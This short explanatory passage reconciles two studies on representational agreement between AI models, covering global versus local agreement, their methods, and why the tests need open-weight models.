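Wu and Khosla find that global agreement is higher than local agreement, while Gröger and colleagues find that only local agreement clearly rises with capability. These results are compatible because the first compares global and local agreement within pairs of models, and the second describes how each changes as models become more capable. For example, local agreement could rise from 0.05 between weak models to 0.15 between strong ones while global agreement stays at 0.50.

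The studies also differ in that one compares vision models with language models by counting shared neighbours, while the other compares language models with one another by correlating the ranks of distances. Wu and Khosla average over all their model pairs, so their main results do not show whether agreement between language models rises with capability.

Both studies used models with openly available weights because the methods require the activations inside a network. Companies with closed frontier models usually provide outputs but not activations, so outside researchers cannot apply these tests to them. Wu and Khosla list closed and much larger models as untested. The developers of closed models could run the comparisons internally, and outside researchers with enough computing power could extend them to the largest open models.
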